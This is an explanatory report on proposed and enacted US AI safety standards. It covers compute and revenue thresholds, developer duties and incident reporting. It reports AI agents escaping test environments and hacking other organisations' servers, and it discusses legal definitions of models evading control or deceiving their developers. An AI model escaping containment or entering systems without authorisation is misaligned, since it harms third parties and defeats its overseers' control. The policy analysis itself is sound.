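# Enforceable AI safety standards: what they would require of developers, who would oversee them, and the risk of censorship

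## What makes an AI safety standard enforceable?

An AI safety standard is a rule about what developers must do to keep their AI systems from causing serious harm. Until recently, most were promises that companies made about their own conduct. Since 2025, several governments have moved towards rules backed by penalties, and by late 2026 the United States Congress had before it several competing proposals for binding federal standards. The proposals differ on what to require of developers and who should check compliance. Some critics also worry that a government with the power to hold back an AI model on safety grounds might use that power against opinions it dislikes.

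These standards concern only a handful of companies. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Laws usually define these models by the amount of computing power used to train them. A frontier developer is a company that trains one, and many rules apply in full only to developers above a revenue threshold. A developer's safety framework is its written plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models, such as help with building a biological weapon. Much of the work under such a plan consists of evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will break a rule to finish a task.

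### The five parts

An enforceable standard for frontier developers needs a definition of who it covers, a testable duty, someone to check compliance, a penalty for violations, and a way to appeal.

Whether a standard covers a company is an early question in enforcement, because a company that can show it isn't covered doesn't need to argue about anything else. A statute can define coverage by computing power or revenue, while a contract names its parties.

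A safety standard is enforceable only if an outsider can tell when a developer has broken it. A requirement to tell the government about a serious incident within three days meets this condition if it also defines a serious incident, but a requirement to "take safety seriously" does not, because no conduct clearly violates it. Whoever checks compliance also needs a right to see the developer's evidence, since nearly all the evidence about a frontier model is on the developer's own servers. Without that right, they have to rely on what the company publishes.

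Penalties range from fines to a corrective order (a binding instruction to fix a named failure) or a stop order (a binding instruction not to release a model, or to withdraw it). Whatever its form, the penalty has to leave the developer worse off than if it had complied. An enforceable standard also needs a route of appeal, because American courts tend to overturn penalties that an agency imposes without a fair hearing, and because officials who never have to justify a decision can easily use a safety rule for other purposes.

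US law already applies a similar test to foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) negotiates agreements with companies whose deals might endanger national security. The law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the committee, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. "Verifiable" corresponds roughly to the testable duty and "monitorable" to the checker. "Effective" is a separate requirement, because a rule can have all five parts and still require something useless, such as a form that nobody reads.

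### Promises, transparency laws and substantive standards

Suppose a developer tests whether its newest model can break into computer networks. The model could escape the test environment and break into a real network.

Under a voluntary commitment, the developer announces that it will isolate such tests. The promise may be precise, and an outside expert may even check whether the developer keeps it. If the developer breaks it, it suffers some embarrassment and perhaps loses customers, but no official can penalise it for breaking the promise itself.

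A transparency law, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes the developer publish its own safety framework and keep to it. If the framework commits the company to running all hacking tests on machines with no internet connection, and an engineer connects one, the state can act. Such a law can have all five parts and still let the developer choose how safe to be. A company that promised only to "consider appropriate isolation" might connect the machine without breaking its promise, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Publication discourages this to some extent, because rivals and journalists can notice the vagueness.

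With a substantive standard, someone other than the developer sets the level of safety or the safeguards. The rule would then require isolation and define what counts as isolation, and a company could not reduce its obligations by promising less. In drug approval, for example, the regulator rather than the manufacturer decides how much evidence of safety is enough. But the rule's writers must know which safeguards work, in a field where models keep surprising their own developers, and a mistaken requirement binds every company at once.

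The line between transparency laws and substantive standards can blur. If a transparency law lets officials reject a safety framework as inadequate, they have begun to set the level of safety themselves.

### How demand for binding rules grew

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary pledges to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulations followed.

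On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up another voluntary scheme. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", so the definition depends on cyber capability rather than computing power. Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to "other trusted partners". These early users may receive the model well before the public launch.

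Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The signed order rules that out, as nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Of the five parts, the order supplies a capable checker and a method for deciding which models it covers, though the method is secret. Developers have no duty to take part, so there is nothing to penalise. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps: major developers could decline to join, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

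The same analysis mentions in passing that the administration had required Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Evidently, a US administration can sometimes stop a model without a general safety standard. A standard would add advance notice of what triggers such an order and a settled way to contest it. Developers arguably have as much interest in both as their critics do.

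In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) developed by OpenAI broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company, according to *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026). Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta also disclosed a testing incident. These companies already had safety frameworks, so the incidents weakened the claim that a company's own framework is enough, although they do not prove that binding rules would have prevented the failures.

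The government kept its response largely private. On 4 August, White House officials talked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about the framework for reviewing models, with no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). A month later, the lead sponsors of state frontier AI laws called the summer's events a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). In a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition urged Trump on 9 September to make the framework public.

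A week after that, on 16 September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders and members of the Senate. The signatories were a mixed group: Consumer Reports and Common Cause signed, and so did the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute, along with five individuals. They set out three demands as the minimum for any federal law:

- The government, and not the AI companies, must set mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
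- Independent evaluations and audits of advanced models must be compulsory, and must reach models that a company uses only internally.
- Federal law must be a floor. States would keep the right to go further, so Congress would have to forgo broad preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

The letter's first demand, for a substantive standard, goes beyond anything a transparency law provides. Its signatories want standards to be "enforceable", but they name no penalty or route of appeal and don't specify which part of the government would write the rules.

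### The Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026

Thirteen days later the administration chose a different course. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose single page of text describes itself as a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) As Mascellino sets out, it contains four layers of control:

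- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developer intends, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team confirms that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
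- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that repairs happen.

The Joint Commitment's layers of checks resemble those that large companies use to guard against false accounts: internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee. In finance, however, the outside auditor compares the books with accounting standards that the company did not write, and a regulator can punish a false report. The Joint Commitment has no equivalent of those standards or that regulator.

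It is clear whom the pact covers, since six companies signed it, though large AI companies such as Microsoft and Amazon did not. The duty is the weakest part of the text. The signatories declare that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, and Martin points out that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a commitment. The firmer word "will" appears only where the companies undertake to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The pact includes an outside auditor, but the company hires it. The pact, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty, so there is nothing to appeal.

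A company that ignored a pledge might still be liable under some other law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception of consumers, but a statement of belief about what companies should do would be a poor basis for such a case. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission. Private lawsuits are another possibility, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack. But a lawsuit of that kind is possible only after somebody has been harmed, and the plaintiffs rely on computer-crime law, not on any pledge.

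In December the commitment became somewhat more concrete. The six companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee. These dates matter for the second of the five parts, because in January anyone can ask a company whether it has an auditor and who that is. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will also write its own standards, and the auditors will start up to a month before the standards they might audit against are due.

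The dates came out of a meeting with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", a line quoted at the head of *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force has no statutory authority, so it is hard to see what it could do to a company that didn't report incidents.

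The pact has defenders. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the pact as "in many ways a positive step" because it sets out a path towards a standard of self-regulation for frontier AI. He added that other questions about governing the technology remain unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

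Remarks by two politicians that week add to the case for self-regulation. Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argued that advances in AI had helped make an earlier House task force's recommendations on the technology obsolete. If both are right, the companies know most about the risks, and they can revise a shared practice faster than Congress can amend a statute. This argument has some force against writing detailed technical rules into law, but much less against legally requiring companies to admit an auditor, because that requirement would not go out of date when the models changed.

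Martin's deeper objection is that safety work competes with capability work for the same staff and computing power, and a company will shift resources towards safety only if a safety failure costs it more than falling behind. He cites Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which showed an operating loss of $8 billion for 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company in that position is under heavy pressure to ship its next model, and a pledge with no penalty does not reduce that pressure. Even signatories Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the pact as only "a start", and the pact itself states that laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

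Companies have meanwhile made more pledges. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that agreed to ten principles for responsible development after a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### Proposals in Congress

On the day Trump signed the Joint Commitment, the Senate's main bipartisan effort on AI safety was stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, had been negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that without an agreed bill, any committee session on the legislation would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. In the House, 26 members, including seven Republicans,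 formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November to refine and endorse legislation. Trump's opposition to a federal law remains an obstacle to all these efforts.

None of the proposals below had become law by early December 2026, and they are at very different stages. A reader can check a bill's clauses against the five parts, but an outline or a framework may leave the penalty or the route of appeal for later drafting, which makes it harder to judge.

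| Proposal | Form, and what is notable about it |
|---|---|
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks | Negotiations on a bipartisan Senate bill; stalled on 29 September 2026, with any committee session put off until after the election |
| Warner, Schatz and Kim bill | Bill from three Democratic senators |
| FRONTIER Act | Legislative text, with revisions from Representative Lori Trahan |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline |
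| Cantwell framework | Framework from Senator Maria Cantwell |
| Anthropic draft | Proposal from a company that the law would itself bind |
| Sanders bill | Bill from Senator Bernie Sanders |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 | Discussion draft as of July 2026; transparency and assessment frameworks, and security testing of frontier models |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 | House bill (H.R. 6356); compulsory evaluation of certain AI models before deployment |

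## Which developers, models and harms would be covered?

Lawmakers can decide whom a frontier AI law covers by the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company, or what the model can do. Most of the laws and bills combine computing power with company size, and bring in capability later.

### Computing power and company size

California's law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold, and it then has some basic duties, such as publishing a short report with each new model. The full duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous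 calendar year.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two figures (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same compute threshold, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and a revenue figure of $500 million, according to the Daily Herald.

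In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill keeps California's compute threshold but sorts companies by both revenue and spending on AI development. Cosponsor Scott Franklin argued that tying coverage to spending would spare smaller innovators, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

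The EU's AI Act starts much lower. Its basic duties, such as technical documentation, begin at 10²³ operations and its heaviest at 10²⁵, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework the company has promoted since June 2026, also proposes a threshold of 10²⁵.

| Law or proposal | Training compute, in operations | Company size |
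|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Full duties above $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending |
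| EU AI Act | 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for the heaviest | No revenue test |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ | More than $500 million AI revenue, or more than $1 billion AI research spending |

The size tests differ in which developers they cover and when. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion on a model above the compute threshold but has no revenue yet. It isn't a large developer in California. Nor would it be one under the FRONTIER Act, which requires revenue as well as spending, but it would be covered by Anthropic's framework, under which either is enough. A start-up whose revenue for the year passes $500 million in the autumn of 2027 doesn't become a large developer in California until January 2028, while the FRONTIER Act would apply its test again on the first day of every month.

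The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for regulating large developers rather than models or uses, arguing that rules about models and uses may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development. A duty on the company also applies before any particular model is finished. But revenue alone would be a poor way to identify these developers, since many companies with $500 million in sales have never trained a model. The laws therefore keep a compute threshold as well.

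### A worked example

Two numbers are enough for a rough estimate of training compute: the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the tokens, or fragments of text, that it learned from. The usual formula is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to correct the parameters during training takes about four more.

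Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American threshold of 10²⁶. The same model would cross that threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens, so the law would apply if it were trained on 45 trillion, which takes 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations. Both totals are about ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The formula covers only the main training run. Developers usually follow that run with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the approaches that worked. SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act all count the computation used in this later stage. The smaller model in the example would cross the threshold after a little over 4 × 10²⁴ further operations, about 4% of the original run. An outsider who knew only its parameters and tokens would wrongly conclude that it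 was exempt.

The laws themselves also have gaps. A model can often give better answers by working longer on each question, but computation at the time of use doesn't count towards the threshold. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can cheaply pass on much of the stronger model's ability, and the American definitions appear to count only the computation spent on the new model. An earlier version of RAISE had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but New York dropped it. CSIS links that tier to concern about DeepSeek-R1, an inexpensive Chinese model, and points out that developers might find other ways to make small models powerful.

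Public estimates suggest that very few models exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to CSIS, as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above it (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those figures, only xAI and OpenAI would be frontier developers in California, while Anthropic and Google would not. Epoch's count is probably too low, because developers seldom publish their totals.

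### Drawing the line by capability

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". SB 53 acknowledges in its opening findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

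Deciding which models are covered by their capability directly addresses Newsom's objection. The European AI Office can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, which places the heaviest duties on its developer. Trump's executive order of June 2026 also uses capability, as measured by classified cyber tests.

Nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists, so a developer can't know at the start of training whether a law based on capabilities will apply. Someone also has to run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether the company is legally required to run them, and the answer is only as reliable as the tests. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, it must consider whether a company can tell in advance that it falls under them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify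 the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria.

SB 53 uses compute to decide who has to look for dangerous capabilities, and large developers then set their own capability thresholds. This order is sensible as long as dangerous models are also expensive to train. If they become cheap to train, the compute threshold has to come down, but the FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce only raise its thresholds by regulation, not lower them. Oddly, the same clause tells the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the thresholds because they let developers do more with less computation. The rule protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach, but it means only Congress could lower the thresholds in response to a cheap and dangerous model.

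### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Coverage also depends on which harms a law addresses. In SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

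- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York copied this definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins its definition with the same words, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as sharing one template. The FRONTIER Act keeps the figures, adds help with cyber weapons, and excludes falls in share value from property damage.

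The limit to a "single incident" excludes many harms. If criminals used a model to steal $1,000 from each of two million people in separate scams, the losses would total $2 billion, but a developer could argue that no single incident came close to the threshold. The American definitions also exclude the opinions that a model expresses. The EU covers more harms than the American definitions do. Its code of practice for developers includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, and the EU's definition of a serious incident can include a single death.

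Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, uses California's figures for a different purpose, to set the conditions under which the government could ask a court to block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's June framework also listed the automation of AI research as a danger. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft addresses that too, but otherwise judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

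Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on preemption. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, also said the draft leaves out some of what the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

### Does a casualty threshold act too late?

Critics of these figures accused the draft of letting technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts", according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Tom's Hardware wrote in the headline of *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* that the bill "only kicks in" at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, replied that setting a threshold for blocking a release does not mean smaller harms are acceptable. Defenders can also point out that the definitions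 concern foreseeable risks, so they can apply before anyone dies.

That reply is correct about the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to assess its models for such risks and publish a summary of the assessment by the time it releases the models.

The reply fails for most of California's incident reporting. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report, and three of them require harm that has already happened. Theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth requires no actual harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

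If nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could argue that California's law didn't require it to report the hack unless the agents had also deceived it. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for stolen weights and loss of control, so a developer would probably have to report an escape like that.

The word "imminent" raises a similar problem. If a model can give expert help with a pathogen today, but an attacker would need a year to use that help, a court might decide the harm is too distant to be imminent. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which makes it easier to argue that the risk exists as soon as the model can give the help. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic's draft would require a finding that the model "imminently" risks killing or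 injuring more than 50 people.

The definitions also set no numerical threshold for probability. They would cover a model with a small chance of killing a million people if a court considered that chance "material", but not a model that was almost certain to kill 40.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer may keep its strongest model for its own staff, who might use it to write code or do AI research. SB 53 and RAISE define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only in-house. Giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment either.

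Some duties still apply. A large developer's safety framework has to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It also has to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, though SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". In California the developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-risk assessments every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" of its choosing. New York's rule is better because the state's office has to agree to any other schedule, while a California company could choose to report once a year and defend that as reasonable. Both states exempt these summaries from public-records requests.

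The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and would extend the government's emergency powers to that use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The summer's incidents are a good argument for covering internal use, because those models escaped from test environments with no customer involved.

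### Models with published weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model. SB 53 has no exemption for such models. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying and modification, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company that first sold access to a model and later published its weights might have to assess the risks again.

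Responsibility for altered copies of a model is less clear. Suppose a small firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and spends 10²² more on removing its safeguards. In California the firm isn't a frontier developer, because the definition is based on the computing power the firm itself has used. The FRONTIER Act is worded more loosely and could be read to include or exclude the firm. The EU places light transparency duties on companies that retrain someone else's model.

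The original developer remains responsible for the foreseeable risks of releasing a model, including the risk that someone will remove its safeguards once it is published. Because the developer can't recall the copies, the assessment before release matters far more than anything an overseer could order afterwards.

Published weights also make it harder to define dangerous help. SB 53 excludes information that is already public, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's open one. The FRONTIER Act repeats that exclusion, but its weapons clause replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". Once a capable open-weight model had been released, later developers could argue that the help their models gave was publicly available too. A court might reject that argument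 because of the exclusion, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to the weapons clause.

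## What would developers have to do?

A developer's duties roughly follow the order in which it builds and sells a model, from a written plan through testing and publication to reporting whatever goes wrong afterwards. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and a bill from the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (the Warner bill) would go further, in different ways.

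### Writing a safety framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and its response to incidents. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

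The statute requires a company to describe only how it "approaches" each subject. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee took this to mean explaining "whether and how" the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks. A company could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it uses none. The FRONTIER Act has a similar list, but the developer must describe how it "carries out" each item, which assumes that it does. The text before the US House of Representatives also directs the new under secretary of commerce to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, so a company that promised very little might break a federal regulation.

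Legislators elsewhere have taken up the idea of a published framework. CSIS sees signs of a consensus around it and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws.

### Assessing risks

Suppose a company worries that its next model could help someone make a pathogen. Under SB 53, it first defines a threshold. It might decide that the model is dangerous if novices using it complete a set of laboratory tasks much more often than novices with only a search engine. It then runs the test. If the model crosses the threshold, the company applies the safeguards in its framework, such as filters on biology questions, and considers whether they are adequate before deciding to release the model or use it extensively in-house.

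The developer chooses the threshold, the test and the safeguards. Neither California nor New York sets a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 forbade deployment that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed that ban.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a fixed level, though only for very large developers. A licensed outside verifier would judge whether such a company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. It would penalise a company for refusing the assessment or misreporting its response. Later regulations would decide when the company must make the repairs that the verifier recommends.

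### Securing model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the monitoring on the developer's servers. SB 53 therefore requires the framework to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording. Both let the company choose its protections, at least until a regulator adds detail, whereas the Warner bill would make security controls mandatory.

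Capping outgoing traffic from the machines that hold a model's weights would slow theft over a network. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy them in under two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. With a cap of ten megabits per second, the same theft would take more than seven days, and somebody would have a fair chance of noticing. An inspector can measure such a cap, so it is easier to test than a duty to provide "appropriate security". But a fixed number in a statute would become outdated, and it might not suit every company's way of serving its customers.

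### Giving outsiders access before release

Neither California nor New York requires developers to let the government or an independent tester test a model before release. California's SB 53 requires developers only to describe their use of third parties, and Trump's executive order of June 2026 only invites them to offer access. The Warner bill would require 45 days of access before release.

An earlier Warner bill set a shorter period but required much more. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and runtime details at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). With the weights, the agency could remove a model's safeguards and measure what it can do without them, which a tester who can only send the model questions cannot do. The weights could then be stolen from the agency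 as well as from the developer.

If testers find a flaw on day 40 of the 45-day waiting period and the developer retrains the model to fix it, the testers will not have examined the version that goes on sale. Restarting the waiting period would penalize the developer for fixing the flaw, but continuing the original count would let an untested change through. A short second check of the repaired part might be a sensible compromise.

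### Publishing a model report

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a smaller frontier developer's report must include a way for users to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them. It can put all this in the "system card" or "model card" that many companies already publish with a new model.

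Companies may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the company must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. The FRONTIER Act would make abuse harder by also requiring the company to send the under secretary an unredacted copy. It would let a developer that first deploys a model confidentially for security reasons postpone the public report, as long as the government receives the report on time.

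### Reporting incidents

California requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* also describes the 24-hour rule. New York allows 72 hours and exempts the reports from its public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

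The FRONTIER Act also sets a 72-hour deadline. An earlier House draft had allowed 15 days, according to the essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A separate House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would have the Department of Commerce decide which models are capable enough to cover. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, according to Capitol Releases.

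A fast report may still contain very little. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence the company must keep. If a model escapes from a test environment, the best evidence is probably the log of every command it ran, but a company could delete that log the day after filing its report. The FRONTIER Act's reporting clause requires the date, the reason the event counts as a critical safety incident and whether it arose from internal use. The under secretary could require more information by regulation, but the clause doesn't require companies to preserve logs.

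### Protecting whistleblowers

Overseers will learn much of what they need to know from employees, if they learn it at all. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing staff who work on safety incidents for reporting a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company.

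Illinois requires large developers to run an internal channel where employees can report concerns anonymously. Developers must update the employee monthly and give directors quarterly summaries. The same staff can also use a state hotline. California's SB 53 already requires a similar channel, so the hotline is the clearer addition, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there rely on the state's general employment law.

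These protections are narrower than they may sound. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. SB 53 would not clearly protect an employee who said the same thing while still in the job, because a general fear is not a specific danger and the public is not on the list of recipients. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident to the under secretary in confidence, but that confidentiality would no longer help an employee if the company guessed who wrote the report.

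### The state laws side by side

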